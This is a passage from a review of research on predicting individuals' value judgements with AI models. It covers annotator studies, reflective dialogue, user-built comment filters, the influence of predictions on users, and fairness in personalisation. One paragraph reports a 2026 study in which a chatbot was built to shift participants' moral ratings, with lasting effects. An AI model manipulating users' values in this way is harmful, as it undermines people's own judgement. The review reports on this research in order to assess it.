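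The population model was the same language model given no examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over all four models and, for conditions with examples, over all four numbers of examples.

| Information about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
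| Judgements, reasons and interface logs | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The researchers recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons. It was right 58.1% of the time on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points more than the same model without examples. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared all 64 settings on the same test judgements. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three settings were significantly better than the population model on harmlessness, and none on helpfulness.

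Reasons may help because they identify which features of a reply mattered to the annotator. If someone prefers the shorter of two replies, the label alone doesn't show whether they like brevity or spotted a mistake in the longer one. The logs don't show this either, and a long pause might mean that the annotator found the choice difficult or was interrupted. He and colleagues gave the models the raw sequence of events and suggest that a summary, such as how often someone reread each reply, might work better.

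More examples helped up to a point. Average accuracy on harmlessness rose from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four, then barely changed with eight. On helpfulness, it rose from 49.1% to 51.9% and stayed there.

### Whether the examples have to be the person's own

Examples from any annotator could improve predictions, for instance by showing the model that annotators often see no difference between replies. To check this, the researchers scored the predictions they had made with other annotators' examples against the target person's labels. On the pairs where this was possible, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. Other people's examples therefore did no better than having none, so the gain seems to depend on whose examples they are. Neither direct test made this comparison.

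The researchers say that the advantage of using a person's own examples grew with the number of examples, but this was true only for harmlessness, where it rose from nothing with one example to about 4 points with four or eight. For helpfulness, it was already 4 points with one example and hardly changed with more. Part of the advantage may come from a special rule for two annotators who almost never answered "neutral". For these two, the system skipped the question of whether they had a preference, so it used information about them that wasn't in the examples.

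The own-majority baseline, a much simpler predictor, did about as well as the average of the 64 settings. It was 1.9 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The recommended setting beat this baseline by about 8 points on harmlessness and about 9 on helpfulness, but the researchers picked that setting after seeing the results and do not report a significance test for the comparison.

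The way the researchers chose examples may explain why the own-majority baseline was hard to beat. People answered "neutral" in 44% of the harmlessness judgements, but the language models did so in only 1% to 2% without examples and between 10% and 20% with them. For the question of whether the person had a preference, the researchers used equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples whenever they could. This showed the model what each kind of judgement looked like but not how often the person answered "neutral", which is information the baseline uses. Stating that frequency in the prompt would be an easy improvement to test.

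Without examples, the four language models predicted one annotator's harmlessness judgements correctly only 5% to 18% of the time, presumably because the annotator usually saw no difference between the options and the models nearly always preferred one. With four examples, average accuracy rose to 77.5%. Most of that gain could come from the models learning that this annotator usually saw no difference.

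### Judgements that depart from the consensus

A model that always predicts the consensus is wrong on every item where Alice disagrees with it. A personalised model that has learned how she differs from other people should get some of these items right, so accuracy on them is a better test of personalisation than overall accuracy.

In the study by He and colleagues, three people judged each pair of replies, and the researchers took the majority as the consensus. Individual labels differed from this consensus 20.2% of the time on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. Their method, PersonaJudge, predicted 36.7% of the dissenting harmlessness labels and 36.0% of the dissenting helpfulness labels, averaged over all settings. They say information about the group could not provide this accuracy.

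That conclusion is too strong. On items where the person dissented from the consensus, a model that guessed at random among the three answers would get 33.3% right. A model that always contradicted the consensus, choosing randomly between the other two answers, would get 50% of these items right but every other item wrong. Results on dissenting labels are therefore meaningful only alongside results on labels that match the consensus. The published figures imply that PersonaJudge departed from the consensus on about 60% of harmlessness items where the person did, but also on 48% of those where the person agreed with the consensus. On helpfulness, the shares were 57% and 42%.

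The researchers see the differences of 12 and 15 points as a sign that the model recognised when an individual would dissent. But the differences could also arise because pairs of replies that divide the annotators are harder. Every dissent from a majority of three involves such a pair, while the cases of agreement include all the unanimous pairs. A population model would probably also miss the consensus more often on divided pairs.

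When both the person and PersonaJudge departed from the consensus, they gave the same answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The replies themselves could also explain part of this agreement, because if two people slightly prefer reply A, a third is probably more likely to be neutral than to prefer reply B. A better test would repeat the analysis with other annotators' examples in the prompt. If the person's own examples predicted more dissenting labels than those did, without causing more errors elsewhere, the extra accuracy would have to come from information about that person.

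Comparing PersonaJudge with the consensus is unfair in one respect, because each person's own label counted towards the consensus. The consensus matched individual labels 79.8% of the time on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness. A fairer comparison is with the label of one of the other two annotators, picked at random. Based on the rates of dissent, that label would match the person's own about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. PersonaJudge matched 49.0% and 52.7% on the same items, so it predicted judgements of helpfulness about as well as another person would, but was clearly worse on harmlessness.

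People who dissented more often were harder to predict. The correlation between a person's rate of dissent and prediction accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. On helpfulness, people who often answered "neutral" were also much harder to predict (correlation −0.89), as expected, since the models rarely give this answer. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often answered "neutral" on harmlessness usually did so on helpfulness too. This habit is easy to measure and might carry over to new tasks, though ten people are too few to be sure.

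### What each kind of data adds

The table compares models with and without data about the person. The last three rows give gains in percentage points for harmlessness and helpfulness, averaged over all language models and numbers of examples.

| Data about the person | Study | Gain over the population model |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and education | Orlikowski and colleagues | Almost none for new people |
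| Usually about 30 labels, used in training | Orlikowski and colleagues | Clear gains on all five tasks |
| One to eight judgements in a prompt | He and colleagues | 3.7 and 0.5 |
| The same, with interface logs | He and colleagues | 0.5 and −0.4 |
| The same, with reasons | He and colleagues | 5.3 and 4.1 |

A user's own judgements are clearly better predictors than demographic traits. A small set of those judgements is more useful when it includes reasons, at least for predicting judgements of helpfulness. For harmlessness, the average difference between examples with and without reasons was small enough to be due to chance.

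Giving reasons also takes much more time. An annotator needed just under a minute to judge a pair of replies and about five more minutes to explain the judgement. The recommended setting used eight examples for each of its two questions, so it required 12 to 16 different judgements. These would take a user between an hour and an hour and a half with reasons, and about a quarter of an hour at most without. Few people would spend that long setting up a support agent. A one-sentence reason might be nearly as useful as several minutes of talking, but He and colleagues did not test shorter explanations.

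Newer language models may not change these gains much, even if they predict people's judgements better overall. The larger instruction-trained models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested matched annotators' ratings more closely, but across all 23 models, size had almost no relation to how much a demographic profile helped. A model that interprets a text better can predict everyone's ratings more accurately without getting better at predicting how readers differ. It is also unclear how much the predictions could still improve, because He and colleagues never asked their annotators to judge the same replies again.

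## Studies in which users shape the model

In the experiments described so far, including the one with active learning, people supplied labels or reasons and the researchers built the models later. In several other studies, people worked directly with a model of their own judgements. They give better evidence about the effort involved but raise a new problem, because answering questions about a judgement may change it.

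### Teaching a system what respect means

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) studied a judgement very close to a value-relevant one. Twenty-one people taught a system what they considered respectful behaviour, and another nine taught it how a self-driving car should act when every option harms someone. All 30 came from one Canadian university.

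The 21 participants watched episodes from a simulated farm with four orchards, each belonging to a different character. A blue character picked up apples and garbage, but earned a reward only for the apples. Participants judged whether this character behaved respectfully, for instance when it entered a neighbour's orchard.

The system learns through a dialogue with two loops. The first helps users to reflect on varied examples:

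1. The software groups similar episodes and picks the most typical one from each group.
2. The user says whether each of these episodes is respectful, and why.
3. A language model lists the features the user seems to rely on, along with others the user could consider.
4. The user explains why each feature does or doesn't matter. If this changes the user's idea of respect, the loop starts again.

The second loop is a form of active learning. The language model receives the whole conversation and estimates, for each new episode, how probable the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful" are. The system then calculates its uncertainty:

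U = 1 − |p(aligned) − p(not aligned)|

An episode is "aligned" if it fits the user's idea of respect. Its uncertainty is one minus the difference between the probabilities that it is aligned and that it is not, so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.90, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The user labels and explains the most uncertain episode, and this repeats until no episode's uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. The finished reward model is the same language model with the whole conversation in its prompt.

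To save time, Blair and colleagues allowed only one round of each loop. Seven of the 21 participants in the farm study and one of the nine in the driving study went through the reflective loop, apparently because their views had changed. The results therefore show little about what a longer dialogue could achieve.

### What reflection added

After the dialogue, every participant labelled the same 50 scenarios. The researchers used these labels to test the reflective model and a version without reflection. That version also received examples with the user's explanations, but its users never saw a list of features to respond to. The researchers also trained neural networks on either one participant's labels or everyone's.

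The table shows *balanced accuracy* for respect and ordinary accuracy for driving. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the scenarios a participant called respectful and its accuracy on the others, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Data from each participant | Respect | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflection | 4 examples for respect, 6 for driving, and the dialogue | 68% | 65% |
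| Language model without reflection | 4 or 6 examples with explanations | 59% | 53% |
| Individual network | 30 labels | 59% | 79% from numbers, 67% from images |
| Pooled network | 30 labels, combined with everyone else's | 48% | 77% from numbers, 77% from images |

Reflection improved the language model's predictions by 9 percentage points for respect and 12 for driving. The driving result is less certain because it comes from nine people, and its uncertainty range is 4 to 27 points. The system used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. A newer model would probably make better use of the same conversation, but it might also benefit less from the reflection if it could work out a user's criteria from the examples alone.

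A personal model seems to have been necessary for respect, since the pooled network did no better than chance. Blair and colleagues conclude that participants had fundamentally different ideas of respect and that their disagreement was more than noise. The conversations with participants partly support this. One participant looked only at whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Only two participants used the same set of features.

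However, the pooled network's failure is weak evidence for this conclusion. Agreement on respect was low but well above chance (kappa 0.336). With two possible labels, this implies that one participant's labels would predict another's with a balanced accuracy of about 67%. The pooled network therefore failed to learn even what people agreed on. It had 21 times as many labels as an individual network, but they all concerned the same 50 scenarios, so they added little new behaviour to the training data.

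By the same calculation, the reflective model's 68% accuracy is only about what a developer could get by asking one other participant, and a consensus of the other 20 would probably do better. For driving, the kappa was 0.460, which means two participants gave the same answer at least 73% of the time, while the reflective model was right 65% of the time.

Pooling worked well for driving partly because participants agreed more. Eight of the nine tried to minimise casualties, and eight considered whether someone was breaking traffic rules. How much pooling helped also depended on the form of the input. When 26 numbers described each dilemma, a network could learn a person's judgements from 30 labels, and pooling made almost no difference. Networks given only images had to learn what the images showed first, so they benefited more from other people's labels. Even for these networks, the margins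 of error overlap because the study was small.

Blair and colleagues' method doesn't save the user time, although they stress that it needs few examples. The dialogue took about 16 minutes for respect and 18 for driving. At participants' labelling speed, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes for respect and seven for driving. The extra time produced a better model of respect than the individual network. For driving, the network that received numbers was 14 points more accurate than the reflective model and needed less than half as much of the user's time.

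In interviews, most participants in the driving study could explain their decisions, but one described relying on "vibes" in several difficult cases. A dialogue can't capture a criterion that the user can't put into words. Explaining may also take practice. In the study of chatbot replies, He and colleagues gave even professional annotators ten practice items, partly to familiarise them with the procedure for explaining their judgements.

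### Labels, rules and prompts

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways other than dialogue for users to shape a model. In the study, 37 people without programming experience built filters for unwanted YouTube comments. The comments came from videos about gun control on a left-leaning news channel. Participants imagined that they had made the videos and could remove whichever comments they chose.

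Each participant first labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", which the researchers set aside for testing. The participant then had 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

- **Labelling:** The user labels comments, and a simple statistical model learns from them. Active learning selects the comments.
- **Rules:** The user lists phrases and combines them. A rule might remove comments that contain both an insult and the name of a political party, unless they mention gun rights.
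- **Prompts:** The user describes unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wish, and GPT-4 applies the description.

The three kinds of filter did not differ significantly in accuracy, but *recall*, the share of unwanted comments that a filter removed, was 21 percentage points higher with prompts than with labelling and 23 points higher than with rules. Precision, the share of removals that were right, was about the same for prompts and rules, so prompts had the highest F1 score.

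These results are compatible because recall can rise without any gain in accuracy. In an invented example, a user wants to remove 35 of 100 comments. One filter removes 20 comments and is right about half of them, so it wrongly removes 10 and misses 25. Another removes 40 and is also right about half, so it wrongly removes 20 and misses 15. Both filters make 35 errors and are 65% accurate, although the second catches twice as many unwanted comments.

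Participants wanted to remove 35 comments on average. Higher recall brought almost no gain in accuracy, so precision was probably not far above 50%. If so, all three methods may have been only slightly more accurate than a filter that removes nothing. Wang and colleagues don't report that baseline or test a filter trained on other people's labels. Their experiment can therefore show which method builds the best personal filter, but not whether building one was worthwhile.

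| Method | Comments reviewed, average | When participants found it easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 133 | They had an intuition but no clear criterion |
| Rules | 127 | They wanted to avoid a particular topic or event |
| Prompts | 53 | They had a clear and general preference |

Prompts also worked fastest, reaching 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. The number of comments users must read also matters, because people who build a filter to avoid abuse may not want to start by reading 130 examples of it.

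However, participants struggled to improve their prompts after this quick start. Some could not get GPT-4 to distinguish mild insults from serious attacks, or threats from harmless uses of the word "shoot". One pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still didn't remove it. Many combined methods by listing forbidden words in their prompts or adding examples of what to remove. With rules, participants could more easily see why the filter had made a mistake, but they couldn't always fix it, because the same word may be offensive in one comment and harmless in another.

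Labelling was less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other methods, though one participant resented making dozens of small decisions when she could have stated her preference. Participants had no clear favourite. Users of a support agent could also find different methods easier for different preferences. Alice, for example, might easily write a rule against playing cards for money, but find it simpler to label a few evenings than to explain why some parties bore her.

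### Help with writing a description

An earlier system, *BYOC* (Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023), offers one way to help people who find it hard to describe their preferences. In the study, 30 people each built a classifier that sorted their own emails into important and unimportant ones. Each user began with a short description of both categories and then went through ten emails. For each email, a language model generated three questions, such as whether all appointments are important or only medical ones. After answering, the user labelled the email and corrected the model's explanation of the label. The model then used this information to revise the descriptions, and the user could edit the final version.

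Users then labelled 20 more emails, half of which served as the final test. All versions in the table except the last used GPT-4 to classify these emails.

| Information about the user's preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
| The same, plus labelled emails | 74.7% |
| The same, plus the user's explanations | 74.7% |
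| The same, plus the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| Only the co-authored descriptions | 90.0% |
| One small model trained on all users' emails | 78.3% |

Users considered 36% of the emails important, so a classifier that always answered "unimportant" would be about 64% accurate. The users' own descriptions gave barely higher accuracy, perhaps because people forgot relevant cases. Several participants said the questions had reminded them of emails they hadn't thought of. But adding the questions and answers to the prompt helped little. Most of the gain came from turning the information into a short description, which may have let GPT-4 apply general criteria without the details of ten emails interfering.

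Bohra and colleagues also take their result as evidence for personalisation, because GPT-4 with the co-authored descriptions beat the pooled model by almost 12 percentage points. But the pooled model was a much smaller language model trained on only 300 emails, so the gap may come from GPT-4's greater language ability. A fairer comparison would be GPT-4 with a single description written for everyone.

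Users rated the experience 8.6 and their willingness to build such a classifier 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, although one called the questions tedious. These ratings may be too favourable because the researchers worked at the company that sells the system and recruited participants through direct connections. They don't report how long users took to answer 30 questions and explain ten labels.

### Correcting mistakes over time

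Many participants in the earlier comparison had difficulty improving a prompt after writing a first version. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) focused on this problem. The system divides the prompt into a general description, a list of what to catch and a list of what to leave alone. It classifies each comment five times, and if the answers differ, it treats the comment as uncertain and requests a label from the user.

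When the filter makes mistakes, a language model suggests a reason for each one, and the system groups mistakes with similar reasons. The user can work on one of these groups, or choose a single mistake and explain what went wrong. The system then proposes small changes to the lists, tests them on comments the user has already labelled, and lets the user select one. The user can also edit the description directly.

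In the lab study, 16 students each built a filter for either political hate speech or comments about food and culture. They labelled 200 comments at the start, then corrected their filter three times. For comparison, an automatic method improved each student's initial filter using only that student's labels. Sessions lasted 93 minutes on average.

Promptimizer's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 63.8% over the three rounds of correction, while the automatic method reached 63.0%. The reported F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.756 and 0.749. These F1 scores can't be right, because an F1 score is never higher than the average of precision and recall, which was about 0.66 for both methods. Still, there is no evidence from either measure that users' guidance improved the filter noticeably more than the automatic method did.

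All 16 participants still preferred to guide the changes themselves, even though they found it mentally demanding. They also rated their own filters as more effective and easier to understand. This may be because they could decide, for example, that racist comments mattered more than merely rude ones, a priority that an accuracy score doesn't reflect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may instead have valued the filters more because they had worked on them.

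The researchers then gave ten YouTube creators a tool based on Promptimizer for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, 23 for moderation and 18 for finding comments they wanted to read, such as constructive feedback or ideas for new videos. Each creator spent about three hours on the study, including interviews. The filters did poorly when a judgement depended on something outside the comment. One creator wanted to catch comments that had nothing to do with the video, but the model had no information about the video's content.

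Six of the ten participants wanted to keep using the tool, and most of the others said they received too few comments to need it. The study required participants to create a filter every week and correct their filters at least three times, so it can't show how much effort they would have made on their own.

### Whether taking part changes the judgement

When they compared labels, rules and prompts, Wang and colleagues assumed that participants already knew what they wanted to remove and only had to communicate it. Blair and colleagues started from *preference construction*, the idea that people in unfamiliar situations often have no finished preference to report and work one out when asked. They cite the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for this idea.

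Questions can reveal views a person already holds and lead the same person to form new ones. Alice may have disliked playing for money for years without having put it into words. A question that reveals this dislike uncovers something that already influenced her judgements. But she may have had no view on whether her card game promotes achievement until she was asked.

The interviews about respect suggest that some judgements changed during the dialogue. Several participants began with simple ideas, such as staying in one's own orchard, and at least seven broadened them after seeing examples that didn't fit. Five people changed their minds or considered something new because of the language model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit and cite research in which reflection made people's stated preferences more stable. But a participant may have adopted a criterion just because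 the system suggested it.

Showing people a prediction of how they will judge something can affect their judgement. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) measured this with tweets about COVID-19 in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*. Their main analysis covers 50 people, who spent about an hour judging whether 78 tweets were accurate. The first 26 judgements trained two identical personal models for each participant. For the next 26 tweets, one model predicted the participant's judgements, but the participant could not see the predictions. For the last 26, the participant saw the other model's predictions. Each model kept learning, but only from the tweets in its own part.

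People's judgements matched the hidden predictions 65.6% of the time and the visible ones 74.7% of the time. The researchers had assigned tweets to the two parts at random and given both models the same initial training, so the models should have been about equally good. People probably shifted their judgements towards the predictions they saw, although they knew the system was meant to learn from their answers and could be wrong. But everyone judged the tweets with hidden predictions first, so practice may also have made their later answers more consistent and easier to predict.

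The difference between the two models grew with the number of labels collected. This could be a problem for a model that keeps learning from its user. If Alice accepts a wrong prediction that she enjoyed an evening, her answer will reinforce the prediction, and the model may repeat the mistake.

The predictions' influence on participants' judgements seemed to disappear for tweets where participants gave reasons. This finding was exploratory, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues offer two explanations. Giving a reason may make people think again, and participants did change their answers more often on tweets for which they gave reasons. But they also tended to explain judgements they were confident about, which a prediction was less likely to influence anyway. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly selecting which tweets people had to explain.

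Of 54 participants who answered questions about the visible model, 36 thought it predicted their judgements at least somewhat well. Some saw it as a useful first filter, while others preferred to think for themselves or wanted experts to decide what was true. Participants may have overrated the model's accuracy if its predictions had influenced the judgements they compared them with. Predictions may also influence value-relevant judgements differently. People may accept a prediction about a factual claim because they are unsure of the facts, but they know more directly whether they enjoyed an evening.

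Moral judgements can be influenced, though. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated how immoral certain behaviour was and then talked to a chatbot designed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency with people who had given high ratings and for strictness with those who had given low ones. The changes were still present at a follow-up in which 47 people took part. The study tested deliberate persuasion, which a support agent would not normally attempt, so it does not show how a neutral question affects a user's judgements.

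*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied something closer to ordinary dialogue. Its 200 participants wrote advice about dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before writing one piece of advice, some talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers introduced as a thinking partner, while the others read a fixed AI-generated answer. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. That is a change in how important values are to people, so a support agent that weighs both importance and effects could give different advice after such a conversation, even if all its predictions of effects stayed the same.

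### Accuracy when the answers can move

If taking part in a study changes people's judgements, a model's accuracy depends on when they supply the test labels. Suppose Alice labels 100 evenings, discusses them with a system, then labels them again and changes 20 of her labels. A model that predicts all her later labels correctly is only 80% accurate on the earlier ones, and vice versa.

| Study | When users gave the test labels | Possible effect on measured accuracy |
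|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues | After the dialogue | Favours the model that received the dialogue |
| Bohra and colleagues | After co-authoring descriptions | Favours the co-authored descriptions |
| Wang and colleagues, labels, rules and prompts | Before building the filters | Counts a real change of mind as an error |
| Wang and colleagues, Promptimizer | Before correcting the filter | Counts a real change of mind as an error |
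| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | With predictions hidden, then visible | Raises agreement when predictions are visible |

The dialogue may have changed what some participants cared about, which could explain part of the gain from reflection. If a participant began to care about garbage during the dialogue, the reflective model had a record of that change, while the version without reflection had to predict the new judgements without it. The 9-point gain for respect may therefore come partly from knowing better what participants already thought and partly from knowing what the dialogue had led them to think. Both kinds of knowledge are useful to an agent that will serve the user afterwards, but if the gain combines them, it can't show how well the system would have predicted the user's judgement if it had asked nothing.

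The email study has a similar weakness. Someone who has just helped to write that all appointments are important may label the next emails to match that description. In the Promptimizer study, the order of labelling and correcting could have had the opposite effect. While correcting the filter, one participant decided that it should not have caught some comments. If such a participant would also have changed labels in the test set, the filter's measured accuracy would be lower because it followed their latest view.

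Researchers could address this by collecting labels for the same items before and after the dialogue. If the dialogue also improves the model's predictions of the earlier labels, it has probably revealed something about the user's existing judgements. A control group should label the items twice without a dialogue, because some answers change anyway, as they did in the kidney studies. If the control group changes 8% of its answers and the dialogue group changes 20%, the dialogue probably accounts for the other 12 percentage points. Collecting labels again some weeks later would show whether those changes last.

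Users can also judge the result directly. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), 960 online participants chose the better of two language model answers a few times. They then compared the answer the system had selected for them with a default answer and a randomly selected one, without knowing which was which. Sessions took about 7.5 minutes. Hiding the method prevents people from favouring a model just because they worked on it, which could have happened with Promptimizer, but the questions themselves may still have influenced their preferences.

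None of these measures shows whether a changed judgement is better than the old one. Researchers could at least check whether users are adopting the system's ideas by randomly varying the features it suggests. In the farm study, for example, the system could mention garbage to only half the participants. If those participants later gave garbage more weight than the others, part of the model's apparent accuracy would come from the system's suggestions.

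## Who gains and who loses in accuracy

Most of the accuracy figures so far are averages, and an average can stay the same while errors shift from some users to others. Developers therefore have to measure fairness separately, as the spread of errors across people and groups.

### Three ways to measure fairness

In this invented example, 100 users want an agent to predict which evenings promote their enjoyment of life. Eighty have common tastes and 20 have unusual ones.

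| | Population model | Personal models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the 80 | 90% | 82% |
| Accuracy for the 20 | 30% | 70% |
| Average accuracy | 78% | 79.6% |
| Gap between the groups | 60 points | 12 points |
| Error rate for the worst-served group | 70% | 30% |
| Users worse off than with the population model | – | 80 |

Personalising raises average accuracy by 1.6 points, but the minority gains 40 points and the majority loses 8. This split could happen because the population model has learned common tastes from thousands of labels, while each personal model has only a few labels from its user. A developer who looks only at the average may decide that personalising isn't worth the trouble.

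Whether the personal models are fairer than the population model depends on the measure of fairness. They greatly reduce both the gap between the groups and the error rate for the worst-served people. But 80 users do worse than under the population model, so the personal models fail a test that requires nobody to do worse.

Each measure can also mislead. A model that is right 30% of the time for everyone has no accuracy gap between groups, but it helps nobody. The error rate of the worst-served group doesn't show whether accuracy fell for anyone else. A developer who refuses any loss of accuracy for anyone would have to keep a model that is wrong about the minority 70% of the time if every alternative were less accurate for someone.

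If the agent could use the better model for each user, the majority would keep its 90% accuracy, the minority would get 70%, and the average would rise to 86%. But it is difficult to find out which model is better for each user.

Real personal models may help unusual users less than this example suggests. In He and colleagues' study of chatbot replies, people who often dissented from the consensus were harder to predict. Group averages also hide differences between members, so some of the 20 might still have a model that is usually wrong about them.

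### How majority labels lead to errors about minorities

A population model often learns from consensus labels, which underrepresent minority views. Suppose a fifth of annotators find a certain kind of joke disrespectful. If a developer takes the majority label of three randomly chosen annotators for each joke, about 20% of the individual labels will be "disrespectful", but only about 10% of the consensus labels will be. With nine annotators per joke, this falls to about 2%. Adding annotators makes the consensus a more reliable record of what most people think, but leaves the model with less evidence that anyone disagrees.

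*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech and offensiveness. On posts that divided the annotators, a model's predictions matched the majority label about 70% of the time and a dissenting annotator's label 30% of the time.

Neither training on the full distribution of labels nor giving a model a separate output for each annotator solved the problem. However, the researchers averaged the separate outputs into one prediction, which they acknowledge can remove the minority's view again. A personalised model would use only the output for the person it serves.

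Majority labels can also hide what whole groups consider harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) described each demographic group's safety labels with a set of rules. Most groups had rules that flagged content the majority had labelled safe. The paper suggests adding these rules to the majority's model. This would help users who want a stricter filter but not those who find the majority too strict, because the added rules can only make content count as less safe.

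Another option is to choose which group's judgments the model follows. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a model that can follow Asian annotators when judging anti-Asian hate speech. This may work better for the people a text targets, but it cannot replace information about the individual.

### A theory of biased consensus

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, analyse what happens when annotators share a bias. They divide items, rather than annotators, into two groups, for example comments that mention a group that faces discrimination and all other comments. They measure bias by the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between the two groups in how often a label such as "toxic" occurs.

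For a majority vote, they prove this upper bound:

gap of the vote ≤ (0.47 / √V) × sum of the annotators' gaps

*V* is the sum of the variances of the annotators' labels in whichever group of comments gives the smaller sum. If all annotators have the same gap, the sum of their gaps grows in proportion to the number of annotators, while √V grows only with the square root of that number. The bound on the vote's gap therefore rises as annotators are added, until it reaches the maximum of 1.

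Suppose each annotator labels 60% of the comments about a discriminated group toxic, but only 50% of other comments, a gap of 10 percentage points. If their labels are independent within each group of comments, a majority vote of three annotators widens the gap to 15 points, and a vote of nine widens it to 23. In practice, annotators will agree about many obvious comments, so the increase will probably be smaller.

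Singer and colleagues also show that if enough annotators are right more than half the time, the gap in the majority vote approaches the gap in the true labels as the number of annotators grows. But in one of their simulations with mostly competent annotators, majority voting amplified bias when there were fewer than 15 annotators. Many datasets have far fewer per item, and the toxicity dataset in their experiments has a median of four labels per comment.

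The reassurance also holds only if there is a true label. Whether a card evening promotes Alice's enjoyment depends on Alice, so even a very large crowd may converge only on what most people would feel.

The researchers' correction method, FairCrowd, adjusts how much support a label needs in each group of comments until the gap falls below a chosen limit. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, as measured by F1. It can stop a filter from flagging one kind of comment too often, but it doesn't make the filter agree with a reader in the minority. A filter could flag both kinds equally often and still misjudge most of the comments this reader finds disrespectful.

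### How using personal traits can harm a group

Personalising can create errors as well as remove them. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where models often use traits such as age and sex. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) argue that anyone who reports a trait should be able to expect a better prediction in return. They propose two conditions. No group should get worse predictions than it would from a model without the traits, and no group should be able to get better predictions by claiming to be another group.

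In their example, a model screens 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep.

| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
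| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error falls by one percentage point, but the error for young men and older women rises. These are training errors, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effects on test data.

One cause is that the model is too simple to capture how the traits combine. The researchers illustrate this with 101 invented patients. All the young men and older women have a disease, and none of the young women or older men do. A model without traits predicts that nobody is ill and makes 50 errors. A model that adds one fixed amount for sex and another for age can get at most three of the four groups right. It makes 24 errors, all on young women, whom the model without traits always classified correctly.

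An agent that predicts enjoyment from age and sex could make the same kind of mistake. If young people and men both like late parties on average, it may wrongly predict that young men like them most.

Choosing a model by its average accuracy can also favour the larger group. In another invented case, one candidate model removes 15 errors, all for group B, and the other removes 10, all for the smaller group A. A developer who minimises total errors will choose the first, and group A will have supplied personal data without getting more accurate predictions.

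Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested models on six clinical datasets. On four of them, including traits in the standard way gave at least one group a significantly higher error rate than the model without traits. They used a 10% significance level, so up to about three of the 28 groups could appear harmed by chance. No method of using the traits avoided harm on every dataset, so they recommend checking each model and giving a group the predictions of the model without traits if those are better.

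### Why harm is hard to detect

In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) judge a personalised model by the benefit to the group that gains least. If that benefit is negative, personalisation makes at least one group worse off. Many studies have too little data to check this.

Researchers trained a model to predict whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Adding age and race made it 0.26 percentage points more accurate on 13,337 test patients, but 2.2 points less accurate for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. However, they calculated that any test of whether every group gained at least 0.2 points could have an error probability above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that a developer would probably keep the model that doesn't use age and race.

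Their formula gives the minimum group size for a useful test. If a model uses one trait with two values and the developer accepts an error probability of 25%, each group needs at least 440 test cases to establish that both gain at least 5 percentage points. For a gain of 1 point, each needs about 11,000. The eight readers in the study of everyday situations supplied only about 570 test labels in total, so even if those labels were independent, the study couldn't have shown whether men and women both gained. The much larger study of posts on X found bigger gains for men and Republicans, but it didn't report whether any group lost accuracy.

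Cornelis and colleagues also prove that two models can be equally accurate for a group but differ in how well their predictions can be explained. A user who supplies personal data may therefore get the same predictions as before but find it harder to see what those predictions depend on.

### Letting people choose

If personalising helps some groups and harms others, one solution is to let people decide whether to report personal data. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, designed systems that tell people how much more accurate predictions about them should become if they report a trait. People who decline should get predictions no less accurate than those from a model without personal data. The systems don't ask for a trait if reporting it brings no expected gain.

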